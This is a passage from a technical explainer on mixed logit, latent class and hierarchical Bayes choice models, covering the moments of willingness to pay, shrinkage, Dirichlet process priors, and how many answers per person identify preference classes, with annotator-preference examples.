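| Triangular | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Uniform | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Lognormal | 14.8 | 165.4 |

They report that the value of an hour is negative for 19% of drivers with the normal distribution, 39% with the triangular and 38% with the uniform. The means and spreads in their formulas imply about 19% for all three, so the two higher figures are probably mistakes. Either way, all three distributions give some drivers a value with the wrong sign.

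The lognormal distribution does, but it has a very long tail. Its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ describe the underlying normal distribution, so a modest error in σ changes the mean greatly. The estimate of σ was 2.37 in the comparison above and 1.81 in a run of a similar model with 2,000 draws. The estimates from that run imply a mean value about a third as large, which would put the lognormal close to the other three. The mean depends largely on the thin tail, and the choice data contain little information about it.

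Some distributions rule out both wrong signs and long tails. Hensher and Greene like a triangular distribution that starts at zero, peaks at the mean and ends at twice the mean. Its standard deviation is always 41% of the mean, so the data can't be used to estimate how much people differ relative to the mean. The Johnson SB distribution uses a logistic function to squeeze a normal variable between two bounds, and it allows more shapes, including one with two peaks. A mixture of several normal distributions can also have more than one peak but, like a single normal, has no bounds.

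Coefficients can also be correlated, for instance if people who dislike delays are less sensitive to price. The analyst then estimates the covariances too, and their number grows quickly with the number of attributes.

### Willingness to pay

In the comparison above, everybody had the same cost coefficient. Analysts often assume this because they want to know people's willingness to pay, the amount of money that would make up for a change in an attribute. Willingness to pay equals the attribute's coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, with the sign reversed for things people like. If the cost coefficient is fixed, willingness to pay has the same distribution as the attribute's coefficient, apart from the units.

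The assumption that every driver has the same cost coefficient can be badly wrong. When Hensher and Greene let this coefficient vary too, and allowed it to be correlated with the time coefficient, the log likelihood rose by more than 270 points with only one extra parameter. If a model leaves out such large differences in how drivers feel about money, some of them will show up as variation in other tastes.

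Letting the price coefficient vary creates a problem because it is the denominator in willingness to pay. If a shopper's coefficient on some feature is 1 and her price coefficient is −0.01, she would pay 100 for the feature. At −0.001 she would pay 1,000, and at +0.001 the formula gives −1,000. A normal distribution for the price coefficient covers all these values, and the mean willingness to pay doesn't exist.

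The reason is that the normal density is nearly flat close to zero. Among people with negative price coefficients, about a tenth as many have coefficients between −0.01 and −0.001 as between −0.1 and −0.01, but each is willing to pay about ten times as much. Each such step towards zero therefore adds roughly the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many steps, so the total is infinite. People with positive coefficients contribute an infinite negative amount in the same way.

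Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, showed that whether willingness to pay has a finite mean and variance depends on how fast the density of the price coefficient falls as the coefficient approaches zero. Cutting off a normal distribution at zero removes coefficients with the wrong sign but leaves the density positive at zero, so the mean is still infinite.

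| Distribution of the price coefficient | Wrong signs? | Mean willingness to pay | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist |
| Normal, cut off at zero | No | Infinite | Infinite |
| Uniform, ending at zero | No | Infinite | Infinite |
| Triangular, ending at zero | No | Finite | Infinite |
| Lognormal | No | Finite | Finite |

Analysts can easily overlook this because they usually compute the mean by simulation, and any single run gives a finite number. Daly and colleagues fixed the coefficient of travel time at −0.05 per minute. In each of ten runs, they drew ten million cost coefficients from each of several distributions, all with a mean of −0.5 per pound. With the triangular distribution, the mean value of an hour was £8.32 and varied by only about a penny between runs. With a normal distribution that gave 5% of people a cost coefficient of the wrong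 sign, the ten means averaged £1.88 and had a standard deviation of £6.57. The uniform distribution produced an average of £60, which is also meaningless because it would tend to rise by about £7 with each tenfold increase in the number of draws.

A lognormal price coefficient solves the problem in principle, though the mean still depends on its tail. *Heterogeneity distributions of willingness-to-pay in choice models* examines another solution, which is to write the utility as

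U = λ(w·x − price) + ε

Here w is the person's willingness to pay for each attribute, and λ is her sensitivity to price, which also reflects how noisily she chooses. The analyst chooses a distribution for w directly, so there is no need to divide coefficients, and mean willingness to pay exists if that distribution has a mean.

Carson and Czajkowski (2019) showed that even when everybody has the same price coefficient, the standard error of willingness to pay is undefined. This is because willingness to pay is a ratio with the price coefficient in the denominator, and the uncertainty in the estimated coefficient leaves some chance that the true one is arbitrarily close to zero. Writing the coefficient as an exponential, so that it can't reach zero, makes the confidence interval finite.

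### What the approximation theorem covers

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. But their theorem concerns a more flexible model than most analysts estimate, so it does not establish that the choice of distribution matters less in practice.

The proof starts from a population whose utilities depend in some continuous but possibly complicated way on the options' attributes and on people's traits. McFadden and Train approximate these utilities with polynomials, which are weighted sums of the attributes, their squares, their products and higher powers. People's utilities differ, so the weights differ too, and the distribution of the weights is the mixing distribution. McFadden and Train then get a mixed logit by adding a Gumbel error so small that it hardly ever changes anyone's choice.

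The x's in the theorem can therefore be any functions of the attributes, as many as the approximation requires, and the mixing distribution can have any shape. Applied studies usually use untransformed attributes with normally distributed coefficients, a model the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't establish how many terms are enough, although McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which simple mixing distributions, or latent class models with few classes, captured quite complex differences in taste.

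*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2026) gives the exact condition for the attributes of a fixed list of options to be rich enough, when the mixing distribution can take any shape. The model has to predict choices from the full list and from shorter ones, since forecasts of what happens when a product disappears depend on both. The condition is that the options' attribute vectors are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one. Apart from coincidences in the data, this requires only that the number of attributes be at least the number of options minus one.

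A linear mixed logit can fail when it has too few attributes. Suppose three answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and length is the only attribute, although three answers require two. People with a positive coefficient on length rank the longest answer first, and people with a negative coefficient rank the shortest first, so no coefficient puts the middle answer first. If everybody prefers the middle answer, it should get 100% of the choices. But for any coefficient β, the model gives it probability 1 / (e^(−β) + 1 + e^β), which is at most a third, so no mixing distribution can raise its share above that.

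Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. In this model, the share preferring the middle answer to the short one and the share preferring it to the long one must add up to 100%, but the true figures are 100% each. Adding the square of length as a second attribute solves the problem, because utility can then peak at a middle length.

Chang and colleagues illustrated their result with four DVDs described by price per disc and number of helpful review votes. A linear mixed logit needs at least three attributes to approximate every ranking of four options, and with these two it could not approximate 12 of the 24 possible rankings. For example, if the second DVD were removed, at most 11% of all customers could switch from it to the fourth under any mixing distribution. Adding the squares and product of the two attributes allowed the model to approximate all 24 rankings.

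They then imagine a shop that sells products 1, 2 and 3 and must drop either 1 or 2. Product 3 earns the most, followed by product 1. The fourth option now stands for buying nothing.

| Share of customers | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Product 3 | Buy nothing |
| 25% | Product 1 | Product 3 |
| 25% | Product 2 | Buy nothing |

The shop should drop product 1, because its buyers would switch to the more profitable product 3. If the shop dropped product 2, a quarter of its customers would leave. A linear mixed logit with the DVDs' attributes can predict at most 14% of customers switching from product 1 to product 3, and at most 11% leaving if product 2 is dropped, so a manager who relied on it could drop the wrong product.

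These limits of 14% and 11% apply to models without a separate constant for each product, and most applied models include such constants. With freely chosen constants, even a plain logit can match any set of market shares when all the products are on sale, but that doesn't guarantee correct predictions when one of them is withdrawn. Chang and colleagues also prove that constants don't fully remove the failure. If half the customers have one of the unreachable rankings and the other half have exactly the reverse, no linear mixed logit comes close to their choices from every list. The customers in all these examples are invented, and the study doesn't show how common such rankings are among real buyers. When there are few attributes, adding their squares and products is an easy precaution, though every extra term needs data to estimate it.

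### From points to clouds

The latent class logit is a special case of the mixed logit. If the mixing distribution consists of a few separate points, the integral becomes a sum over those points, weighted by the share of people at each:

P(i) = Σₛ πₛ exp(βₛ·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βₛ·xⱼ)

This is the latent class formula. Bierlaire's *Mixtures of models* presents the continuous and discrete cases as two versions of the same idea.

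In practice the two models are even closer, because simulation also replaces the continuous distribution with points. The table with five draws shows the same calculation as a latent class logit with five classes of 20% each. The models differ in what the analyst estimates. In a latent class logit, each class has its own coefficients and share, so five classes with one attribute have nine free parameters. In the simulated mixed logit, μ and σ determine all the points, so the analyst estimates two parameters whether there are five draws or 5,000. Fixed-grid estimators combine the two approaches by fixing a large number of points in advance and estimating only their shares.

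In 2013, Greene and Hensher described a model that includes both, the latent class mixed logit. Each class has its own mixing distribution in place of a single set of coefficients:

Lₙ = Σₛ πₛ ∫ [Πₜ P(yₙₜ | β)] f(β | θₛ) dβ

To estimate the combined model, the analyst simulates the integral separately for each class and then averages the results, weighting each class by its share. The model reduces to the latent class logit if the standard deviation of tastes is zero within every class, and to the mixed logit if there is only one class.

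Suppose that 70% of annotators belong to a class whose coefficients on length have a mean of +2, the other 30% belong to a class with a mean of −2, and the standard deviation within each class is 1. The analyst can still describe two classes, but annotators in the same class can now have different coefficients. Individual estimates can also fall outside the range between the two means, so with a long enough record, the estimate for an annotator whose true coefficient is +5 can come close to +5.

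The extra flexibility makes the classes harder to tell apart. If two equally large normal classes have the same standard deviation and their means are less than two standard deviations apart, the combined distribution has a single peak and looks much like one broad normal distribution. An ordinary mixed logit may then fit the choices almost as well with fewer parameters. Like the latent class logit, the latent class mixed logit can also stop at a local optimum during estimation, and each attempt from new starting values takes longer because it requires simulation.

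## How does hierarchical Bayes estimate one person's tastes from a few choices?

Suppose an annotator compares three pairs of answers that differ by one unit of length and picks the longer one each time. A logit fitted to her choices alone can't estimate her taste for length, because a higher coefficient always makes the three choices more probable. Hierarchical Bayes combines her choices with those of the other annotators. If tastes in the population are normal with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.8, as in the earlier example, the estimate of her coefficient is 2.2.

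Marketing researchers routinely have to estimate a household's tastes from a few purchases. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, note that scanner panels rarely have more than 20 purchases per household in a product category. The usual large-sample formulas for a choice model can require as many as 1,000 observations per parameter.

### Three levels

The hierarchical logit has three levels:

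1. Given person n's coefficients βₙ, her choices follow an ordinary logit.
2. Each βₙ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. μ and Σ have distributions of their own, called priors, which express what the analyst believes before seeing the data.

The first two levels are the mixed logit. The third lets the analyst use Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution, called the posterior, for all the unknowns: the population's mean and covariance and every person's coefficients.

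Analysts usually choose vague priors, but the prior on Σ can still matter. Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2021), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Choice Models*, use an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices, with three more degrees of freedom than there are coefficients. This has roughly the effect of adding one imaginary person to the sample per degree of freedom. With 20 coefficients, that means 23 imaginary people, who have little effect among 500 real respondents but a large one among 30.

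### One cycle of the sampler

No formula exists for the posterior of a hierarchical logit, so analysts simulate it. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a long sequence of draws, each depending on the one before, that in the long run visits each region of values as often as its posterior probability requires. One cycle goes like this:

1. Draw a new μ. With a vague prior, this is a draw from a normal distribution centred on the average of everybody's current coefficients, with covariance Σ/N for N people.
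2. Draw a new Σ from an inverse Wishart distribution that combines the prior with the spread of the current coefficients around μ.
3. For each person, propose new coefficients close to the current ones, and either accept or reject them.

Drawing each unknown in turn, given the current values of the others, is called Gibbs sampling. Steps 1 and 2 are easy because they don't involve the choices, which contain no further information about the population once everybody's coefficients are given. Step 3 is harder because a logit and a normal distribution don't combine into a distribution that a computer can draw from directly. The usual solution is a Metropolis step.

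Suppose an annotator picked the longer answer twice and the shorter one once, the current μ is 0.8, the current standard deviation is 1.8, and her current coefficient is also 0.8. The program adds a random step to her coefficient and arrives at 2.6. Her three choices have probability 0.060 at 2.6 and 0.148 at 0.8, and the population density at 2.6 is 61% of the density at 0.8. The ratio of the posterior density at 2.6 to that at 0.8 is therefore 0.060 × 0.61 / 0.148, or 0.25, so the program moves her coefficient to 2.6 with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves it at 0.8. When the ratio is above one, the program always makes the move. If it never moved to less probable values, the draws would approach the peak of the posterior and stay there.

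The size of the random steps needs tuning, because the program rejects most large steps and small ones hardly change anything. Rossi and Allenby warn that an analyst may stop a slowly moving chain and conclude that the posterior is very narrow, when the draws haven't had time to spread out. They recommend trying the sampler on simulated data first.

Goeken and colleagues ran 210,000 cycles for each model. They discarded the first 110,000 to remove the influence of the starting values, and kept every hundredth draw from the rest. The average of a person's 1,000 remaining draws is the estimate of her tastes, and their spread measures its uncertainty.

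### Shrinkage

The effect of the population on a person's estimate is easiest to calculate when her own data yield an estimate b with normal sampling error. For a single coefficient,

Posterior mean = μ + w(b − μ), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of tastes in the population and s² is the sampling variance of b. The formula is only approximate for logit choices, and the approximation is poor when there are very few choices.

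Suppose that the population has mean 1 and variance 1, and that two people both have an own estimate of 3:

| Sampling variance | Weight on own estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

Sampling variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the second person has answered about 16 times as many questions as the first.

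Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. If everyone's sampling variance is 4, the mean squared error is 4 when each person's estimate uses only their own answers, 1 when the analyst ignores those answers and assigns everyone the population mean, and 0.8 when the analyst uses shrunken estimates.

But shrinkage can give a badly wrong estimate for someone with rare tastes and few answers. Suppose a person's true coefficient is −2, three standard deviations below the mean. With a sampling variance of 4, an estimate from her answers alone would be right on average, but her shrunken estimate would average 0.4, which has the wrong sign. The shrunken estimate is negative only if the estimate from her answers alone is below −4, which happens 16% of the time. The analyst may not be able to detect the error from the reported uncertainty, since a 95% interval around 0.4 runs from about −1.4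 to 2.2 and excludes the true value. If she gave enough answers to reduce the sampling variance to 0.25, the shrunken estimate would average −1.4.

In this example, shrinkage increases the expected squared error only for people more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, who make up 1.4% of a normal population. A real population can contain many more people with unusual tastes than a normal one.

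The same asymmetry appears with logit choices. The annotator who picked the longer answer all three times got an estimate of 2.2, while an equally consistent annotator who picked the shorter answer all three times would get −1.5.

### Fewer answers than coefficients

In older, ratings-based conjoint surveys, analysts usually estimated part-worths by least squares, which required each person to rate more product profiles than there were attributes. Complex products therefore needed long questionnaires, which lower response rates and may bias the answers. In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (1996), Peter Lenk and colleagues asked whether a hierarchical model could estimate part-worths from fewer profiles per person.

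When a person gives too few ratings, many sets of part-worths fit her answers equally well. The population distribution makes some of these sets more probable than others, partly through the correlations in Σ. Suppose two part-worths each have variance 1 in the population and a correlation of 0.6. If a person's answers raise the estimate of her first part-worth by 0.4, the estimate of her second rises by 0.24, even if none of her questions varied the second attribute.

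Lenk and colleagues took people's ratings of a full set of profiles and deleted some of the ratings at random. The hierarchical model still recovered the differences between people and estimated individual part-worths, even when so few ratings remained that least squares had no unique solution. Nobody knew the respondents' true part-worths, so this tests the model less directly than simulated data would. A choice survey would probably need more questions than a ratings survey to reach the same accuracy.

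They also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between more people and more questions per person. When everyone rates the same profiles, the best design has more people and fewer profiles each if tastes vary a lot relative to the noise in the ratings. A simplified calculation for the mean of one coefficient shows why. With N people and T answers each, the variance of the estimated mean is

(τ² + v/T) / N

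where v is the noise variance of one answer. More answers per person reduce only the second term in the brackets, whereas more people reduce both. Suppose that τ² is 1, v is 4, recruiting a person costs as much as 16 answers, and the budget is worth 2,400 answers:

| Answers per person | People | Variance of the estimated mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 0.0167 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.0150 |
| 16 | 75 | 0.0167 |

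Eight answers per person is best here for estimating the population's mean. If τ² were 4 instead of 1, four would be best. But the best number for estimating the mean may be too small for estimating each person's tastes. With τ² equal to 1, the weight on a person's own data is 0.5 after four answers, 0.67 after eight and 0.8 after 16.

In a second design, different groups of people rate different blocks of profiles. By adding people to each group, the analyst can shorten the questionnaire without losing accuracy about the population. Both results assume that people answer equally carefully however long the questionnaire is. If long questionnaires make the answers worse, the case for short ones is even stronger.

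### Individual estimates from a classical mixed logit

An analyst can also estimate individual tastes without putting priors on μ and Σ. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, first estimate the population parameters θ by maximum simulated likelihood and then apply Bayes' rule to each person:

h(β | yₙ, θ) = P(yₙ | β) f(β | θ) / P(yₙ | θ)

This is the formula for posterior class probabilities with a density in place of the class share. The analyst estimates the mean of this distribution by taking draws from the population, weighting each by the probability of the person's choices given that draw, and averaging. In the earlier table of five draws, for an annotator who picked the longer answer twice and then the shorter one, the weighted average coefficient is 0.91, compared with an exact value of 0.84.

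The same weights can be used to forecast the person's next choice. The forecast is the probability of the whole series including the new choice, divided by the probability of the series so far. In the example population, an annotator picks the longer answer three times out of three with probability 38.7% and four times out of four with probability 33.0%. An annotator who has picked it three times out of three will therefore pick it again with probability 0.330 / 0.387, or 85%. Putting that annotator's estimated coefficient of 2.2 straight into the logit formula would give 90%, which is too high because it ignores the uncertainty about the annotator's tastes. Goeken and colleagues cite research in which forecasts of market shares were considerably more accurate when they used the individual draws instead of each person's average.

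Revelt and Train tested the method on 50 simulated data sets of 300 customers each. The customers chose between three options, and two of their four coefficients varied with mean 1 and variance 1.

| Choices per customer | Average absolute error of the estimates | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

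After 50 choices, the average error was still 0.25. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Revelt and Train used the true population parameters, which an analyst would have to estimate.

An analyst could misread the last column in two ways. One is to mistake the spread of the estimates for the spread of tastes, and conclude after one choice per customer that customers differ less than half as much as they do. The other is to divide the spread of the estimates by the spread of tastes, get 40%, and conclude that the method has captured 40% of the differences. The average error has fallen by only 10%, because the estimates also move away from the truth for some customers.

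If the model is right, averaging each person's whole distribution of tastes, rather than only its mean, gives back the population distribution. Revelt and Train suggest checking the model this way. But if the mixing distribution is normal, the average has the same mean and variance as the estimated population distribution at any peak of the likelihood, even a local one, whether or not tastes are normal. Only a difference in shape, such as a second peak in the average, is then evidence against the model.

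The main difference from hierarchical Bayes is how θ is treated. If the analyst treats the estimate of θ as exact, the individual distributions are usually a little too narrow. Hierarchical Bayes redraws μ and Σ in every cycle, so the individual draws reflect the uncertainty about them. Revelt and Train get a similar effect by drawing θ repeatedly from its estimated sampling distribution and averaging the results. With many people in the sample, the estimate of θ is precise and the two approaches should give similar answers.

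They also applied the method to a survey in which customers chose between four electricity suppliers 8 to 12 times. They predicted each customer's last choice from the earlier ones, and found the predictions "far more accurate" with the customer's own distribution than with the population's alone.

### More than one bell curve

All the estimates so far shrink towards a single centre. If the population consists of distinct groups, few people may have tastes near that centre. Goeken and colleagues point out that the normal distribution's thin tails pull the estimates for people with unusual tastes towards the population mean, which can hide new structure in the data.

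A mixture-of-normals prior replaces the single normal with several, one for each class, each with its own share, mean and covariance. It describes the same population as the latent class mixed logit, and with enough normals it can approximate skewed distributions. In each cycle, the sampler also assigns every person to a class at random, with probabilities that depend on the classes' shares and on how well each class's normal fits that person's current coefficients. It then updates the shares, along with each class's mean and covariance based on its current members.

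Suppose that 70% of people belong to a class with mean +2 and 30% to a class with mean −2, and that tastes have a variance of 0.25 within each class. The population as a whole then has mean 0.8 and variance 3.61. For a person whose own estimate is −2, the two priors give:

| Sampling variance of own estimate | Posterior mean with one normal | Posterior mean with two normals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
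| 1 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

With two normal distributions, the estimate moves mostly towards the smaller class, to which she probably belongs. This helps members of a sizeable minority, but it helps much less when a person's tastes match neither class. If someone's choices alone give an estimate of 0 with a sampling variance of 1, the estimate moves to 0.6 with two normals and to 0.2 with one.

Classes can swap labels during a run, as they can between fits of a latent class logit, so the individual estimates are safer to report than the class means.

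### Leaving the number of classes open

Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Models Using a Dirichlet Process Prior*, object that choosing the number of classes in a finite mixture requires many separate estimations and fairly difficult tests. Goeken and colleagues instead start with nine classes and let the sampler empty unneeded ones.

How easily an empty class regains members depends on the prior for the class shares, a Dirichlet distribution. They set its parameter to 5 for every class, which works like adding five imaginary members to each. With 300 people and nine classes, a class that has lost all its real members still has an expected share of 5/345, or 1.4%, so people can easily return to it. With a parameter of 0.1, the expected share would be 0.03%, and an empty class would mostly stay empty.

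A Dirichlet process prior removes the fixed limit on the number of classes. It assigns people to classes as if they arrived one at a time. Each newcomer joins an existing class with probability proportional to that class's current size, or starts a new one with probability α / (α + n), where n is the number of people already assigned and α is the concentration parameter. The tastes of a new class come from a base distribution that the analyst specifies. In the simpler version, all members of a class have identical tastes, as in a latent class logit, while in the Dirichlet process mixture, each class has its own normal distribution of tastes.

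The concentration parameter largely determines how many classes the analyst expects before seeing any choices. For 500 people, the expected numbers are:

| Concentration parameter | Expected number of classes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 |

Many of these classes would have only a few members. The choices then change the number of classes, but the prior may still influence it when each person has made only a few choices. A very wide base distribution also tends to leave fewer classes in the posterior, because a new class drawn from it will usually have tastes that fit nobody.

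Analysts can put a prior on the concentration parameter instead of fixing it. For their survey of tyre buyers in several countries, Goeken and colleagues chose a prior that allowed for one to 50 classes. Changing this range made little difference to their part-worths, fit or number of classes, which is reassuring, though a stable number of classes isn't necessarily the true number.

*An approach to improve the predictive power of choice-based conjoint analysis* (Voleti, Srinivasan and Ghosh, 2016) is the broadest comparison of these priors on real surveys. It compares latent classes, a single normal, a mixture of normals and both kinds of Dirichlet process on 11 data sets, which vary in the number of respondents, questions and attributes. The Dirichlet process mixture predicted the most choices correctly on all 11. That is very unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show how large the advantage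 was. The single normal came second on average, ahead of the more flexible mixture of normals, and it was also close behind the Dirichlet process mixture in the tyre survey.

These percentages only measure how often a person chose the option to which the model gave the highest probability. If an annotator prefers longer answers, length coefficients of +1 and +3 give the same prediction for every pair that differs only in length, so a model can predict her choices well even when its estimate of the strength of her taste is far off. To measure how close the estimates are to people's true tastes, researchers have to simulate the choices.

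## When do choices contain enough information to identify the classes?

Suppose that half of a population chooses A over B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If each person answers once, 50% of the answers are A. A second population, in which everybody chooses A with probability 0.5, also produces 50%, so an analyst can't tell the two apart, however many people answer. Two answers per person are enough to distinguish them, because both answers are A for 41% of people in the first population (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) and 25% in the second.

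Data identify a model's parameters if only one set of values, apart from the labels of the classes, could produce the distribution of the data. If the parameters aren't identified, no estimation method can fix the problem. Maximum likelihood will stop at one of many equally good solutions, and in hierarchical Bayes the prior will determine how much weight each solution gets. Even if the parameters are identified, a real sample can be far too small to estimate them well, because identification only concerns what could be learned from an unlimited sample.

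### Two answers from the same person

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, measure lasting disagreement about a pair of answers without assuming any classes or attributes. They code A as +1 and B as −1, and define lasting disagreement as the variance of people's average answers across the population. If a person's two answers are independent given her tastes, this variance equals the covariance between first and second answers, and also twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. In the divided population, these figures are 50% and 18%, so the variance is 2 × 0.32 = 0.64. In the uniform population, both are 50%, so the variance is zero.

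Independence is a strong assumption when people answer the same question twice. Suppose everyone in the uniform population first chooses A with probability 0.5, but 64% of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Both answers are then A in 41% of cases, the same share as in the divided population.

Forced choices also make people pick an answer when they find the two equally good or impossible to compare. If they toss a coin, they look the same as people whose preferences are noisy. Saravanan and colleagues prove that researchers can't learn how common this is from repeated answers, but can by letting people abstain. In their simulations, which used 512 single answers and up to 64 repeated pairs per question, only repeats and abstentions together reliably sorted questions into noisy, divisive and unanswerable ones. Their sample-size theorem guarantees a 95% chance of sorting one such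 question correctly only with about 9,000 or more repeated pairs, so it is of little use for planning a survey.

### 2K − 1 answers for K classes

Two answers show that people differ, but they don't identify the classes. The populations below all choose A half the time on a single question:

| Population | A twice out of two | A three times out of three | A four times out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
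| Everybody at 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 41% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| 61% at 0.82, 39% at 0 | 41% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
| Continuous, with most people near 0 or 1 | 41% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

The second and third populations have quite different classes, yet they give identical data until people answer a third time.

If everybody answers the same question T times, the analyst can observe what share of people chose A never, once, twice and so on up to T times. These T + 1 shares add up to one, so only T of them can vary freely. A model with K classes has K choice probabilities and K − 1 free class shares, or 2K − 1 parameters. The analyst therefore needs at least 2K − 1 answers from each person, or three for two classes, five for three and seven for four.

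That number is also enough. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, the share of people who choose A on each of their first t answers is the population average of pᵗ, so T answers reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵀ. Suppose two sets of K classes have the same averages up to the power 2K − 1. Subtracting one set's class shares from the other's leaves weights on at most 2K different values of p. For each power of p from 0 to 2K − 1, multiplying the weights by that power and summing must give zero. That makes 2K linear equations in at most 2K weights. Since the values of p all differ, every weight must be zero, so the two sets of classes are the same. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, credit the result for two classes and three answers to papers by Blischke and Teicher from the 1960s.

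The proof assumes that the number of classes, K, is known. The last row of the table comes from a continuous distribution, the beta, yet it matches the two-class population exactly for three answers. Three answers therefore identify two classes only if the analyst already knows there are two.

Even then, classes that lie close together require very large samples. Suppose that in one population half the people choose A with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, while in another 80% choose A with probability 0.55 and 20% with probability 0.3. Two answers per person can't separate these populations at all. With three answers, 14.00% of the first population and 13.85% of the second pick A every time, and telling the populations apart with any reliability takes more than 40,000 people. For the second and third rows of the table, fewer than 100 would be enough.

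The 2K − 1 rule also assumes that answers are independent within a class. Zhang and Martinez studied this assumption with language models as graders. Each graded item takes the place of a person, its true label (right or wrong) is its class, and its repeated gradings are the answers. They collected 52,500 gradings from seven models, with ten per item and prompt. Gradings of the same item agreed far more often than its class could explain. On the benchmark's balanced half, ten gradings carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. In all 42 settings, an ordinary two-class model's 95% interval for how often graders marked wrong items as right missed the value computed from human labels.

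They then let items in the same class have different probabilities, much as a latent class mixed logit lets people in the same class have different tastes. This adds one parameter, for the correlation between gradings of an item. They proved that four answers can leave two solutions and that five identify the model for almost all parameter values. On the balanced half, the new intervals contained the true values about 90% of the time. Analysts who suspect that members of a class differ should therefore collect more answers than the simple rule suggests.

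### Different questions and known attributes

Surveys seldom repeat a question, and different questions can be more informative. If everybody answers the same T different yes-or-no questions, there are 2ᵀ possible sets of answers. The shares of people giving each set must sum to one, so 2ᵀ − 1 of them are free. K classes have KT + K − 1 parameters, because each class has its own probability for every question. With four classes, five different questions give 31 free shares for 23 parameters, whereas a single repeated question would need seven answers from each person. This count can rule a model out but can't show that it is identified, since some of the 31 shares may carry the same information as others.

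Known attributes also help when utility is a weighted sum of them, because every question then gives evidence about the same coefficients, and people needn't all see the same pairs. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that such data identify the whole mixing distribution, whatever its shape, so the result covers both latent classes and continuous tastes. Related proofs had required an attribute that varies over a very wide range, but theirs needs only small variations. It also needs only one choice per person, from at least three options.

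The reason for the third option becomes visible when the options are nearly alike. Suppose one answer is longer than its rivals by a small amount x, and the rivals have equal lengths. Writing E for the population average, the share choosing the longer answer is

Two options: 1/2 + E[β]x/4 − E[β³]x³/48 + …

Three options: 1/3 + 2E[β]x/9 + E[β²]x²/27 + …

By varying x, the analyst can recover the averages of the powers of β one at a time. All the powers appear when there are three options, but the even ones are missing when there are two, because the logistic curve is symmetric around one half. The analyst needs one of those missing averages, E[β²], to measure how much tastes vary around their mean.

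The earlier example about answer length shows what can go wrong. Its population had 70% of people with a coefficient of +2 on length and 30% with −2. Compare it with one in which 40% have +2 and the other 60% don't care about length:

| | 70% at +2, 30% at −2 | 40% at +2, 60% at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer of two answers, one unit apart | 65% | 65% |
| Longer of two answers, four units apart | 70% | 70% |
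| Middle one of three answers, one unit apart | 12% | 25% |
| One longer and one shorter choice in two comparisons, one unit apart | 21% | 38% |

The first two rows would agree for any difference in length. A developer with one comparison per annotator couldn't tell whether 30% of people strongly dislike long answers or nobody does. A choice among three answers would separate the two populations. People who care about length, in either direction, avoid the middle answer, while people who don't care pick it a third of the time. Linking two comparisons by the same person also works.

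This ambiguity arises only when some people's tastes are the mirror image of others' on every attribute, or when some people are indifferent to all of the attributes. In a latent class logit without such classes, one comparison per person is enough in principle to identify the classes, although classes that nearly mirror each other need very large samples. Normal mixing distributions always include people with mirror-image tastes. If the mean is zero, for example, the population splits 50–50 on every pair, whatever the standard deviation.

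The two-option formula does contain E[β], so single comparisons of similar options identify the mean taste. This requires the options to be described by attributes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, for rewards without this structure, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. If 65% of people prefer one answer to another, the average difference in utility could be 0.63 if everyone has the same tastes, or 0.8 if people are divided as in the first column of the table.

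The theorem of Fox and colleagues has three further conditions, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, restate for annotators:

- The averages of the powers of β must not grow too fast. Normal and uniform distributions meet this condition, and so does any finite set of classes. The lognormal, a popular choice for price coefficients, doesn't. An analyst who assumes a lognormal can still estimate its two parameters, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the data could reveal that shape.
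- Attributes must vary continuously around the point where the options are alike. Yes-or-no attributes don't qualify.
- Tastes must be independent of the options people see. This fails if annotators write their own prompts and people with different tastes ask about different things.

### Rankings without attributes

Sometimes the analyst has no data on the options' attributes, only people's comparisons or rankings of the options. Each class then has a separate utility for every option. If people compare pairs, the model is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which Fang and colleagues describe as "notoriously difficult to analyze". If they rank more than two options, it is usually a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, which treat a ranking as a series of logit choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. One ranking of four options therefore contains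 three linked choices.

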